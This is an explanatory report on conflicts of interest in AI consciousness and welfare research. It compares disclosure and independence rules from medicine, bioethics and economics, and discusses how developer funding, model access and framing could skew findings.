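# Conflict-of-interest disclosure and independence rules for AI consciousness research

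## What counts as a conflict of interest in AI consciousness research

AI consciousness researchers study whether AI systems, especially the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have experiences or could come to have them. Researchers in a related field, AI welfare, study whether things can go well or badly for these systems and, if so, what people would owe them. Philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists work on both questions at universities and nonprofits, and increasingly at the companies that build the systems. These companies, usually called developers, also pay for some of the outside research and control access to the models that outside researchers study.

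Medicine has long had rules for researchers who take money from the makers of the drugs they test. These researchers declare the money, register their methods, and sometimes keep the sponsor away from the data or refuse the funding. Philosophy, which supplies much of the argument about machine consciousness, has few such rules. O'Connor and Callender call its norms for declaring conflicts "basically non-existent" in *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*, a post accompanying their 2026 open letter to philosophy journals. Whether medicine's rules would suit a field that relies more on argument than on trials depends first on what those rules guard against.

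### Conflict, bias, misconduct and opinion

The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine. In 2009 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine, drawing on 1993 work by the political theorist Dennis Thompson, defined it as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's professional judgement about a primary interest. The definition appears in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*. The primary interest is whatever the professional role exists to serve, such as the patient's welfare for a doctor, or a correct account of whether a system is conscious for someone studying AI consciousness. A secondary interest is anything else that could sway the judgement, such as income, promotion, recognition or a favour to a friend. Most secondary interests are legitimate, and they do harm only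 when they outweigh the primary interest in a decision.

Because this definition is about risk, a conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest sways anyone. Bias is a distortion in the judgement itself. A philosopher on a developer's payroll has a conflict even if their paper is scrupulously fair, and someone who has taken no money from anyone can still be badly biased. A conflict is not misconduct either. The Embassy of Good Science's *Conflict of interest*, a guide to research integrity, treats conflicts as no breach in themselves, though they make a breach more likely.

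Holding a view is not a conflict of interest either. In a 2020 survey of 1,092 philosophers, 39% said that some future AI systems will be conscious, according to an MIT Technology Review report that Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarised. Neither they nor the philosophers who disagreed have a conflict merely because of their answer. The distinction is less clear when someone's career depends on the view. A neuroscientist who has spent twenty years building one theory of consciousness stands to gain recognition if assessors adopt it, and the US Office of Research Integrity observes that non-financial conflicts of this sort are found throughout academic research. Policies still concentrate on money because, according to the National Academies committee, it is easier to count and to regulate fairly, not because it is more corrupting than ambition.

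People who learn that they have a conflict of interest often take offence. A researcher may protest that she would never let a grant influence her. The committee replies that outsiders cannot reliably judge motives, and that a serious attempt to do so would be slow and intrusive. She may also ask to be judged on her work and not her finances. The committee answers that many people who rely on a finding cannot evaluate it, and that those who can may do so only after the damage is done. It adds that many research decisions are close calls, with plausible reasons for several different choices, so whether others accept a choice depends partly on whether they can trust the person who made it. Nearly all decisions in AI consciousness research are close calls of this kind.

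### Where judgement enters an assessment

An assessment of AI consciousness is a structured attempt to judge whether a system is conscious, or has welfare, from its architecture, behaviour, internal activity or self-reports. Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and their collaborators developed one prominent method, which uses "indicator properties". The assessor takes the features that leading scientific theories associate with consciousness, checks which of them the system has, and treats systems with more of them as more likely to be conscious. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, a sceptical survey of the field, thinks this method can support little more than tentative comparisons between systems.

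An assessor must first choose which theories to use, and that choice can determine most of the result. Global workspace theory holds, roughly, that a state is conscious when the system broadcasts it widely to many specialised processes. Its leading advocate, Stanislas Dehaene, argued with two co-authors in 2017 that a few straightforward changes could make self-driving cars conscious. The neuroscientist Anil Seth and the philosopher Evan Thompson instead tie consciousness to the way living things continually rebuild and maintain themselves, which no chatbot does. An assessor who gives weight to Dehaene's view will conclude that conscious machines are quite close, while one who sides with Seth may rule out today's systems entirely. Schwitzgebel argues that nobody can tell which view is right, and that this will remain so for decades.

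Then the assessor has to turn a theory into things to look for. This means deciding how widely information must spread inside a language model to count as a broadcast, and whether the model's statements about itself count as evidence at all. The developer's training shapes those statements, a problem with no obvious parallel in drug research. In *A warning about 'model welfare'*, Mustafa Suleyman (2026), who runs Microsoft's AI division, criticizes Anthropic, the developer of Claude, on this point. He notes that Anthropic trains Claude on a "constitution" that calls Claude's moral status uncertain, so when Claude expresses the same uncertainty, this is evidence only of the training. He is right, and if a developer trained a model to deny having feelings, its denials would be no better as evidence.

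Finally, someone has to decide what probability of consciousness justifies a headline or a change in how people treat the system. Schwitzgebel thinks that even a system with every feature on the list might reasonably be given much less than a 50% chance of being conscious. At each of these points, a careful person could decide either way without making a mistake that a reviewer would catch, so a secondary interest can influence the decision.

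### The ties

Employment is the most obvious tie to an AI company. Futurism, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have all hired people from fields such as psychology, philosophy and ethics to work on machine consciousness and AI welfare. DeepMind's recruits include Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge researcher. O'Connor and Callender write that technology companies' money reaches academics who stay in universities through labs, centres, fellowships and consulting. Daniel Greco, a philosopher who commented on their post, volunteered that he does contract work for an AI company, though he has not published on AI in philosophy journals.

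Other ties are easier to overlook. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (Hagendorff and Meding, 2020) counts job offers and scientists' own companies among the sources of industry bias. Job offers are an awkward case because the hope of one could influence a young researcher long before there is anything to declare. Shares matter more now that Anthropic is a public company and anyone with a brokerage account can buy its stock.

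Whether paid travel counts as a tie is disputed. Patrick Lin, another philosopher who replied to O'Connor and Callender, doubted that a reimbursed conference trip does, because travelling to conferences is part of an academic's job. O'Connor answered that ordinary disclosure policies cover travel gifts, and Callender recalled the trips to the Bahamas and Paris that drug companies once bought for doctors.

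Access may turn out to be the most important tie between researchers and developers in this field. The National Academies committee thought that companies exert influence mainly through money, because they cannot hand out professional rewards such as scientific prizes. An AI developer comes closer to being able to. Anyone who wants to look inside a closed commercial model, or to examine one before its release, needs the developer's permission, and a paper that nobody else could have written helps a career a good deal. In-kind support such as model access, computing credit or unpublished data involves no payment, so a disclosure form that covers only funding will miss it.

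### Which way a developer's interest points

The sponsor of a drug trial clearly wants the drug to work, and readers can adjust for that. It is much harder to say what an AI developer wants consciousness research to find.

One argument is that developers gain when people take machine consciousness seriously. A product that might have a mind sounds extraordinarily advanced, and users who believe it has one may grow attached to it. Schwitzgebel expects some companies to encourage the belief for that reason, and also to limit their liability for whatever their systems "freely" choose to do. Futurism goes further and charges that AI companies think it is in their interest to keep the question as open as possible, partly because wild scenarios are easier to discuss than the technology's mundane harms. Futurism is referring to Anthropic's statement that it remains "deeply uncertain" whether its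 models have experiences that matter morally, but that "we think the question is serious enough to study carefully".

The opposite argument is that if AI systems had welfare and developers accepted duties towards them, those duties would restrict what a developer could build, test and sell. Schwitzgebel notes that even standard safety measures, such as shutting a system down or testing it by deception, might violate the rights of a conscious one. Before its stock market listing in November 2026, Anthropic told investors of a similar but smaller risk: its approach to model sentience could lead it to adopt more restrictions than its competitors, according to Newsroom America's summary. Elgan (2026), in the unfriendly column *Is AI conscious?*, reports that a mild restriction already exists. From November 12, Anthropic's usage policy forbids customers from "sustained and needless abusive or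 cruel behavior" toward Claude.

A developer that wanted to avoid such costs would want to conclude that AI is not conscious, and at least one executive firmly says so. In September 2026, Suleyman wrote, "AIs are not conscious. They do not feel, experience, or suffer." He says he is alarmed because a system trained to think it has rights may be impossible to control, and he does not cite cost. But his conclusion is also the cheaper one for a company that sells AI as a tool. The definition of a conflict applies equally to him and to Anthropic's welfare researchers, and it does not imply bad faith in either case.

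Neither case is conclusive. The cost argument rests on a company document, but companies list many remote possibilities as risk factors, and a mention there doesn't show how large the risk is. The advertising argument is an inference from what companies say, and Futurism gives no figures showing that talk of consciousness sells anything. A developer might even benefit from the question staying open. Tobacco in Australia, a reference work on tobacco control, lists "inconclusive" findings showing that more research was needed among the industry's gains from funding research. But Schwitzgebel defends deep uncertainty about AI consciousness on philosophical grounds in a full-length book, so a conclusion of "we can't tell" isn't good evidence that somebody paid for it.

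Readers therefore cannot correct for all developer ties in the same way. A tie to Microsoft and a tie to Anthropic might bias research in opposite directions, so readers would need to know which developer is involved, and even then they would be guessing at the direction of the bias.

### Conduct and reporting

The best-known review of how funding influences research lists six routes, according to Medical Xpress (2017): the framing of questions, the design of a study, its conduct, the analysis of data, selective reporting, and "spin" in the conclusions. This report groups them into four. A sponsor's interest can affect which questions researchers take up, how they conduct a study (including its design and analysis), which results they report, and how they frame their conclusions.

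Medical researchers have measured how sponsorship affects finished studies. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a Cochrane review by Lundh and four co-authors, included 75 papers that compared company-sponsored research on drugs and medical devices with research that had other sponsors. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Two assessors extracted the data from each paper, and the reviewers pooled the figures as risk ratios. A ratio of 1 means no difference between company-sponsored and other studies, and 1.27 means an outcome appeared 27% more often in the company-sponsored ones.

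| Outcome, sponsored against other studies | Papers pooled | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy results favour the sponsor's product | 25 | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Overall conclusions favour the sponsor's product | 29 | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Harms results favour the sponsor's product | 4 | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 6 | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |
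| Satisfactory blinding | 13 | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 |

The first row means that if 50 of 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 63 or 64 of 100 sponsored studies would. The Cochrane reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for that figure, low for conclusions and very low for harms. The interval for harms is so wide that we can learn almost nothing from it.

The last row is surprising. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who is getting which treatment. The reviewers found no difference on the other standard checks, such as how researchers randomised patients and followed them up, or on selective reporting of outcomes, at least as the standard tools measure it. Sponsored studies therefore looked at least as careful as the rest but still reported more favourable results, a gap that a reader would miss by checking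 only the methods section. The reviewers attributed the gap to an industry bias that the standard tools do not detect. Some of it could have a more innocent explanation, since companies presumably prefer to pay for trials of products that already look promising, and this kind of comparison cannot fully separate the two.

Selective reporting could also occur in AI consciousness research wherever researchers can choose which data to report. For example, a developer's team might put a model through forty behavioural tests for signs of distress and write up only the nine that gave a clear pattern. Every reported result would be real, but readers would not know about the other thirty-one tests.

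### How true findings mislead

In December 1953, the heads of six American tobacco companies, alarmed by evidence that smoking causes cancer, agreed to use scientific research to counter it. The following year they hired a respected geneticist, C. C. Little, to run a research committee, which sent a pamphlet of favourable findings to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) recounts this history and uses a mathematical model to test whether such a strategy could work without anyone lying.

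The model has two treatments. Everyone in it knows that treatment A works half the time. Treatment B works slightly more often, say 55% of the time, but nobody is sure whether it is slightly better or slightly worse than A. Each simulated scientist starts with a random degree of belief in B. In every round, the scientists who favour B try it a fixed number of times and share their results, and all the scientists update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. A group of policy makers, initially sceptical of B, watches some of the scientists and updates too. The modellers then add a propagandist who wants the policy makers to prefer A. Each round, he passes on only the scientists' genuine results in which B happened to do badly, without running any experiments or falsifying anything.

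He has plenty to pass on. If B really works 55% of the time, about 26% of experiments with ten trials will still show it succeeding in fewer than half. With 100 trials per experiment the share falls to about 13%, and with 1,000 to less than one in a thousand. Across many settings Weatherall and colleagues found that the scientists became all but certain of the truth while the policy makers became nearly certain of the falsehood. They describe a policy maker's average belief in B as a tug of war:

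B(t+1) = Y_P × Y_S × B(t)

Here Y_S, the scientists' influence, is always greater than 1, and Y_P, the propagandist's influence, is always less than 1. If their product is below 1, the policy makers' belief in the truth shrinks with every round, so they do worse the longer the scientists take to agree.

In a second version, the propagandist pays for his own research and publishes only the failures. His best plan is to split the work into the smallest possible studies. A single experiment of 1,000 trials would almost certainly support B and leave him nothing to publish, but 1,000 experiments of one trial each would give him around 450 failures.

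Small, noisy studies and a long controversy help the propagandist, and the controversy over AI consciousness is likely to be very long. The comparison is limited, though, because the modelled scientists can count their successes, and the reported results come from runs in which they converged on the right answer. Consciousness researchers have no agreed measure of success and show little sign of converging on any answer.

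### Choice of question and framing of conclusions

The tobacco companies also paid for good research on other things. They promoted work on asbestos, air pollution and coal smoke as causes of lung disease, and all three do damage lungs. In *Industrial Distraction*, O'Connor and Freeborn (2025) name this practice and give Coca-Cola as another example. The company funded research on exercise and body weight, some of it through a group called the Global Energy Balance Network. Critics objected that good science about exercise drew attention away from sugar, but they did not accuse the scientists of fraud or poor work.

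O'Connor and Freeborn use a small causal model to show how accurate research can mislead even a perfectly rational reader. Suppose she thinks it 80% likely that a population drinks a lot of sugary soda and, independently, 80% likely that it gets little exercise. She puts the chance of rising obesity at about 0.836. Sound new research then persuades her that inactivity without the soda would produce rising obesity with probability 0.9, and the two together with probability 0.95. The research doesn't change her overall estimate for rising obesity, so she must lower the probability that soda without inactivity would produce it to at most 0.525. She now thinks soda is less harmful than she did before, although nothing she read was false.

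An agenda effect is a skew in a whole literature that comes from which questions get funding, and it can occur even when every paper is sound. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* (Kumar 2026) applies the idea to philosophers. An AI company could fund philosophers who argue that life without jobs can still be meaningful, and not fund others. The philosophers it funded might believe everything they wrote. In consciousness research, a developer could fund a dozen careful papers on whether chatbots suffer and none on how chatbots affect lonely users, or the reverse.

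A conflict of interest can affect how an individual paper frames its argument. A grant cannot make a valid argument invalid, as Kumar says, but the author still decides how much room to give each objection and how strongly to state the conclusion, and readers do not see those decisions. Anthropic and Suleyman, for example, share many premises, but their framing would leave a reader with opposite impressions. According to Newsroom America's summary, Anthropic reasons that today's AI might not be conscious but that nobody can know for sure. Suleyman concedes that the science of consciousness is unsettled, but he holds that no evidence suggests AI is conscious today and that calling the matter uncertain creates a false equivalence.

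Kumar thinks developers' money is a minor problem in philosophy because academics have stronger incentives to criticize AI: journals and grant-makers reward such criticism, and AI makes academics' own jobs harder. These incentives also count as secondary interests under the definition. In the discussion under his post with O'Connor, Callender replied that industry-backed work on tobacco and climate change was also a minority of the research but still did great damage. Kumar's evidence concerns AI ethics as a whole, and in consciousness research it is unclear which conclusion would count as criticism of the industry.

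The size of any of these effects in AI consciousness research is unknown. The field has no well-known counterpart to the Cochrane review that compares the conclusions of authors with and without developer ties. The nearest measurement comes from machine learning and covers only disclosure. Hagendorff and Meding searched 10,772 papers from three major conferences between 2015 and 2019. Roughly 15% to 20% of the purely academic papers acknowledged a company, but only three papers in the whole set contained an explicit conflict-of-interest statement.

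The medical method would be difficult to repeat in AI consciousness research. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that the method works because most trial reports declare their funding and trials within one area are similar enough to compare. A tally of consciousness papers would also require deciding which ones favour the sponsor, and no one could do that with confidence.

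Reformers have four remedies to choose from, most of them with a long record in medicine:

- Disclosure, in which authors publish the ties that could reasonably appear to bear on their work.
- Fixing methods in advance, in which researchers commit publicly to their theories, indicators and thresholds before they see any results.
- Separation, which denies whoever pays for a study or supplies the model any say over its design, analysis, conclusions or publication.
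- Refusing developers' money and replacing it, if possible from a pooled fund that no contributor controls.

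## Disclosure rules in medicine, bioethics, economics and competition law

Disclosure is the easiest of these remedies to adopt because researchers can keep their grants, consulting contracts and shares as long as they tell readers about them. American medicine has the most developed system, in which journals, universities and drug companies all have reporting duties.

### The journal form

The standard disclosure form comes from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose member journals require every author to complete it. Authors first list all support for the paper itself since they began planning it, however long ago that was, including money, study materials, help with the writing and publication fees. For the past 36 months, they also list grants, royalties, consulting and lecture fees, expert testimony, travel, patents, seats on boards, shares, gifts of equipment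 or services, and any other financial or non-financial interests. For each item, they name the organisations involved or write "none". The form sets no minimum sum for disclosure.

Under ACNR's *Author Disclosure*, a neurology journal's copy of the form's instructions, someone writing about the epidemiology of hypertension, for example, should declare ties to every maker of blood-pressure drugs, even if the article mentions none of those drugs. By the same standard, someone writing about whether language models could be conscious would declare ties to every company that makes them, including those whose models the paper never discusses.

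An earlier version of the medical journals' disclosure form required authors to report "potential conflicts of interest", so they had to decide which ties might look bad. The editors proposed dropping that approach in *A Disclosure Form for Work Submitted to Medical Journals* (2020), partly because the form's old title implied wrongdoing. Authors now list their relationships, and readers decide what to make of them.

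ICMJE's *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest* also requires authors to describe in the published paper any part the sponsor played in designing the study, collecting and analysing the data, and writing the report. They must state any restrictions on publication and how much of the data they could see. This may be more useful than the list of fees, because readers who learn that a company chose the measurements as well as paying for the study know where to look for a problem. Peer reviewers and editors must consider and declare their own ties too. ICMJE treats deliberate omission as misconduct, although a journal on its own has few ways to catch it.

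### The university's duty and the public register

A regulation of the US Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health (NIH), applies to American universities that receive federal health research money. Researchers must tell a designated university official about any "significant financial interest" related to their professional work, including interests held by a spouse or dependent children. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Promoting Objectivity in Research* (2018) sets the threshold for a listed company at $5,000, counting a year's pay from the company plus the current value of any shares. For an unlisted company, more than $5,000 in pay counts, and so does any shareholding. Grant's *NIH Finalizes Conflict Rules* reported that the income threshold was $10,000 before the rules changed in 2011.

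The official then decides whether the research could affect the researcher's interest, or the company in which they hold it. If so, the official must judge whether the interest could "directly and significantly" affect the design, conduct or reporting of the research. If it could, the researcher has a financial conflict of interest, and eCFR's *Responsibilities of Institutions regarding Investigator financial conflicts of interest* requires the university to manage it.

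Managing a conflict can mean much more than publishing it. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) gives seven examples:

- disclosing the conflict publicly
- telling the people who take part in the study
- appointing an independent monitor
- changing the research plan
- changing who does the work
- reducing or selling the financial interest
- ending the relationship

The university must have its plan in place before it spends any of the grant, and must then check that the researcher follows it. It must also report the conflict to the funding agency and make the details, including an approximate dollar value, available to the public. If someone fails to report a conflict in time, the university has 120 days to review the research for bias. NIH's *Financial Conflict of Interest*, last updated in June 2026, confirms that these duties still apply.

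The rule would fit AI consciousness research awkwardly. It covers only work with Public Health Service funding, which a typical philosophy paper does not have. It also excludes a researcher's salary from the institution that applies for the grant and, if that institution is a company, the researcher's shares in it, so an AI developer's staff applying through the developer would have no significant interest in their employer to report. For other researchers, a single share in an unlisted AI developer would count, but a few thousand dollars' worth of shares in a listed one could fall below the threshold.

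Medicine's third system relies on companies to report payments, so it does not depend on researchers being candid. The Physician Payments Sunshine Act of 2010 requires makers of drugs and medical devices to report what they give to doctors and teaching hospitals, and the government publishes the reports in a searchable register called Open Payments. *Data Collection*, from CMS, the agency that runs the register, lists the 2026 reporting threshold as $13.82 per payment, or $138.13 for the year's total of smaller payments.

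The Open Payments register lists $14.67 billion for 2025, according to PALTmed's *CMS Publishes Program Year 2025 Open Payments Data*. This includes $9.50 billion for research, $3.92 billion for other payments such as consulting and meals, and $1.25 billion in ownership or investment interests. The recipients included 667,898 physicians. Because the companies do the reporting, anyone can compare a doctor's published disclosures with an independent record. No similar register exists for AI developers' payments to academics.

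### What disclosure does to the person who discloses

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, describes the best-known experiment on disclosure, in which people guessed how much money was in a jar of coins. The guessers saw the jar briefly from a distance and earned more for accurate guesses. Each received advice from another participant, who had looked at the jar closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was too high. Only some of the guessers paired with the second group knew how their adviser was paid.

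Advisers suggested about $16.50 on average when they had no conflict, about $20 when they had a hidden conflict and about $24 when the conflict was disclosed. Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but by too little. The average guess was about $14 with an unconflicted adviser, $17 with a secretly conflicted one and $18 with an openly conflicted one, so disclosure left the guessers worse off than secrecy did.

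Cain and his co-authors suggest two reasons why disclosure made the advice worse. An adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice may exaggerate to compensate. An adviser may also feel less guilty about giving biased advice after warning the listener of the conflict.

Unlike the advisers in this game, academics have reputations to protect, must get their arguments past reviewers, and rarely have a single number to inflate. But guessers who knew about the conflict knew that the advice would be too high, whereas readers of AI consciousness papers often can't tell which conclusion would serve a developer's interest.

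*Nothing to Declare* (2014), by Sunita Sah and Loewenstein, found that when advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest, they were more likely to turn it down if they would have to disclose it. Disclosure may therefore help partly by discouraging people from acquiring ties they would have to declare, though disclosure can't have that effect on someone whose tie is their job.

### What readers do with a disclosure

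Peer reviewers ought to be especially good at using disclosures, and a large randomised trial tested whether they do. Leslie John and three colleagues ran it at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* and published it in the BMJ in 2019. It covered 838 reviewers and 1,480 manuscripts submitted between 2014 and 2018. Half the reviewers, chosen at random, received the authors' full ICMJE disclosures before they began, and the rest did not. All the reviewers scored the manuscripts for quality from 1 to 5.

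Reviewers gave manuscripts an average score of 2.70 without the disclosures and 2.74 with them, a difference of 0.04 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.14). Manuscripts whose authors had conflicts scored no worse when reviewers knew about the conflicts. The trial can't show whether those manuscripts deserved lower scores, but if they did, disclosure didn't lead reviewers to lower them.

Other readers do trust research less when they learn of a conflict of interest, at least when asked about it. For *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) surveyed academic economists and a representative sample of 1,500 American adults. Each participant read nine short descriptions of study findings and said how far they believed each one. They then learned of a conflict, chosen partly at random, and said how it changed their trust. On average,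 trust fell by 28%. For the economics studies, it fell by 34% among the public and by 25% among leading economists.

| What participants learned about the study | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| Author received a $10,000 consulting fee from an interested company | −37% |
| Author received a $1 million consulting fee | −44% |
| Data were public | +4% |
| Data belonged to a private company | −20% |
| Data belonged to a company and the result suited it | −27% |
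| Company kept the right to review the paper | −52% |
| Company gave up the right to review the paper | +12% |

The company's right to review the paper reduced trust in the author more than a million dollars did. Making the fee a hundred times larger reduced trust by only seven more percentage points. Barrios and colleagues take this to mean that people worry less about researchers selling their results than about motivated reasoning, in which researchers sincerely convince themselves of a convenient conclusion. The finding about review rights is relevant to research on closed AI models, because developers control access and may attach conditions.

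The 28% understates how much less people value a conflicted paper, because they already suspect that some papers are conflicted before they read any disclosure. A simplified version of the researchers' model shows why. Let an unconflicted paper be worth 1 and a conflicted one 1 − d. A reader who expects a share p of papers to be conflicted starts out valuing a paper at 1 − pd. On learning of a conflict, she lowers this to 1 − d. If r is the fall in trust that the survey measures, then:

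r = 1 − (1 − d) / (1 − pd), which gives d = r / (1 − p(1 − r))

Barrios and colleagues classed 39% of recent papers in the *American Economic Review* as potentially conflicted. With p = 0.39 and r = 0.28, d also comes to about 0.39, so a conflicted paper is worth roughly 61% of an otherwise identical one. That matches their own estimate. (It is a coincidence that both figures are 39%.)

These percentages are less reliable than they look. Participants chose from phrases such as "somewhat" and "seriously", which the researchers decided to count as changes of 20% and 50%. The researchers also told participants what the survey was about, and only 18% of the leading economists and 8% of the others replied. The differences between the rows are therefore more reliable than the size of any one figure. Survey participants also had little besides a one-line finding and the disclosure, whereas reviewers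 in the BMJ trial had a whole manuscript to judge.

Evidence from citations avoids some of these problems because it records what researchers did. *Do Conflict of Interests Disclosures Work*, by Christian Leuz and co-authors, examined medical journals whose policy changes led authors to disclose conflicts. After an author disclosed a conflict, an earlier article by the same author received fewer citations. A service that recommends important new studies to family doctors was also 7% to 16.5% less likely to pick papers with disclosed conflicts, according to Barrios and colleagues' summary. Readers therefore seem to discount work by authors with disclosed conflicts, though by much less than they say they would.

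Readers may not discount sponsored papers by the right amount. Barrios and colleagues pooled reviews from medical journals and found that industry-sponsored studies were on average 1.4 times as likely as others to report significant results that favoured the sponsor. The gap was much smaller in randomised trials than in observational studies, which give researchers more freedom in how they analyse the data. A reader who discounts every sponsored paper by the same amount will therefore often be wrong. Philosophical argument gives authors even more freedom, but nobody has measured the bias there, so readers have no figure on which to base a discount.

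Expertise may not help either. When an author had taken $1 million from a financial company, economists who study industrial competition lost 36% of their trust in the paper, but financial economists lost only 15%. When a paid expert witness had written a paper on a supermarket merger, the competition economists lost less trust than the financial economists. Barrios and colleagues suspect that researchers readily admit that others are biased, but not their close colleagues. However, Magali Eben, a competition lawyer, told ProMarket that she is more suspicious in her own field because she knows who might have had funding. Both reactions are plausible in AI consciousness research, a small field where reviewers will often know the author.

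### Disclosure as a record

A better defence of disclosure than its effect on the individual reader is that many statements together let researchers study how money affects a whole literature, even though a single statement may tell a reader very little. In their Cochrane review, Lundh and colleagues could compare sponsored and independent trials only because they could find out who had paid for them. The Open Payments register has had similar uses. According to its website, medical journals published 786 articles about it over ten years.

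A record also lets people catch omissions. In 2018 ProPublica and the New York Times compared the papers of José Baselga, chief medical officer of the Memorial Sloan Kettering cancer centre in New York, with the federal register, which companies fill in. They had reported paying him about $3.5 million since 2013, but he had left industry ties out of dozens of articles, and his journals had not noticed. He resigned within days.

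This defence requires complete statements that people can search and compare. A sentence of thanks in an acknowledgements section is much less useful. A missing statement is ambiguous because readers can't tell whether the author had no ties or didn't mention them, so a rule that makes authors write "none" is better than one that lets them stay silent.

### Beliefs, reputations and other non-financial interests

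Medical editors disagree about whether disclosure forms should cover more than money. The ICMJE lists personal rivalries, academic competition and "intellectual beliefs" among the interests that may be, or appear to be, conflicts. Lisa Bero and Quinn Grundy object in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (2016) that everyone has beliefs, training and personal experience, so a label covering all of these would apply to every researcher. Researchers also cannot avoid having a point of view in the way they can refuse a company's money.

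They also fear that the label could exclude people from a panel because of their identity or experiences, and draw attention away from money, where the evidence of bias is strongest. They would handle differences in outlook by choosing a varied panel and asking its members to be open about their views.

Charles Foster made a similar point satirically on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog. Foster wrote that an ethicist's upbringing shapes their conclusions more than any drug company's fee could, so journals should collect testimony about each author from spurned lovers, dismissed cleaners and fellow members of the darts team. One commenter replied more seriously that the less readers know about an author the better, because they then focus on the argument.

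*Dangers of Neglecting Non-Financial Conflicts of Interest in Health and Medicine* (2018), by Miriam Wiersma, Ian Kerridge and Wendy Lipworth, takes the opposing view that ambition, loyalty and ideology can distort research as badly as money can. It argues that these interests shouldn't be ignored just because they are hard to define, and that they are hard to separate from financial ones, since reputation brings in grants and consulting. In the same year, John Ioannidis and John Trepanowski argued in the medical journal JAMA that nutrition researchers should disclose their advocacy work and even their own diets, because many are personally committed to the diets they study.

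Much of this dispute comes from treating a belief and a stake in that belief as the same thing. Bero and Grundy are right about beliefs, but a scientist who has built a career on one theory of consciousness does have a secondary interest in it. That interest doesn't necessarily call for disclosure, because the scientist's publications already show the commitment, whereas readers can't see a consulting contract until someone reveals it. Readers in the survey by Barrios and colleagues also worried less about such commitments. They valued papers by authors with a long record of similar findings 13% less, the smallest reduction for any type of conflict.

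The American Economic Association has a workable compromise, which is to require disclosure of relevant funding but not of personal beliefs. Under its *Disclosure Examples*, someone writing about family planning need not declare their religion, but someone writing about tax must declare money from a foundation with a pro-market ideology, even if the foundation did not fund that paper. Applied to AI, a philosopher would not have to declare a belief that machines can be conscious, but would have to declare a grant from a group that campaigns for or against AI rights.

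### Bioethics

Bioethicists debated company money about ten years before economists did. By the end of the 1990s, biotechnology companies such as Geron, which worked on embryonic stem cells, had set up ethics advisory boards, and drug companies were giving money to university bioethics centres. In 2000 the drug company Eli Lilly stopped its annual gift to the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, after the centre's journal ran articles critical of Prozac, which Lilly made. Newspapers began covering the subject the following summer.

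Carl Elliott, a bioethicist at the University of Minnesota, warned in *Pharma Buys a Conscience* (The American Prospect, 2001) that paid ethicists look like watchdogs but that companies can use them as show dogs. The company gains respectability from its association with them whatever they conclude, even if they write nothing false.

In 2002, a task force convened by two American bioethics and health-law societies published *Bioethics Consultation in the Private Sector*, which accepted paid consulting in principle and set conditions for it, including openness about the relationship. These were recommendations, with no penalty for ignoring them. Compliance is hard to judge because there is no well-known count of how often bioethicists declare company payments. Many of them now publish in journals that follow medical rules, so they have to make the same declarations as doctors.

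Disclosure does little to address Elliott's main complaint. If a company wants people to know that it consults ethicists, disclosing this in a paper does it no harm and may help it. The same could be true of an AI developer that employs well-known philosophers to think about the welfare of its models.

### Economics

The 2008 financial crisis led economists to adopt their disclosure rule. Academic economists had advised the public on how to regulate banks while working for banks, and the documentary *Inside Job* made some of them notorious. *Dangerous interconnectedness* (Carrick-Hagenbarth and Epstein, 2012) examined 19 prominent economists from two groups that had proposed financial reforms. It used CVs and media archives and found that 15 had worked with private financial institutions. Thirteen of those 15 mentioned no such tie in any of the academic publications the study covered from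 2005 to 2009. Eleven of the 15 had also written or spoken in the general media or given testimony, and eight of those 11 disclosed no financial ties there.

The sample was small and not random, but Reuters had found something similar on a larger scale. Academics failed to disclose private financial affiliations in almost a third of the 96 testimonies it examined from two congressional committees. The American Economic Association (AEA) set up a committee on disclosure in response to Epstein's efforts, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly. The AEA adopted new principles on January 5, 2012, which it announced in *American Economic Association Adopts Extensions to Principles for Author Disclosure* (2012), and they took effect that July.

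The AEA's *Disclosure Policy* requires authors to name whoever paid for the paper and every "interested party" that has given them $10,000 or more over the past three years. An interested party is anyone with a financial, ideological or political stake related to the article. Authors must also declare relevant board positions, paid or unpaid, the same ties of close relatives and partners, and whether anyone else had the right to review the paper before it circulated. Authors with nothing to declare must say so. If an author leaves something out, the journal can reverse its acceptance or publish a note about the violation.

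Economists thought harder than most about payment in kind, because companies often control the data they need. The AEA's policy counts access to data as support. In one of its examples, an author must declare a consulting job that ended four years ago, outside the three-year window, because the data from that job were part of the payment. In another, an author must declare that a company wants to check the paper, even though the check is only for confidential information. Both examples would apply if an AI developer lent a researcher an unreleased model and asked to see the draft for security reasons.

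In doubtful cases, the AEA says authors should declare a tie if they, their institution or a reasonable person would be embarrassed to have a journalist or colleague discover it later.

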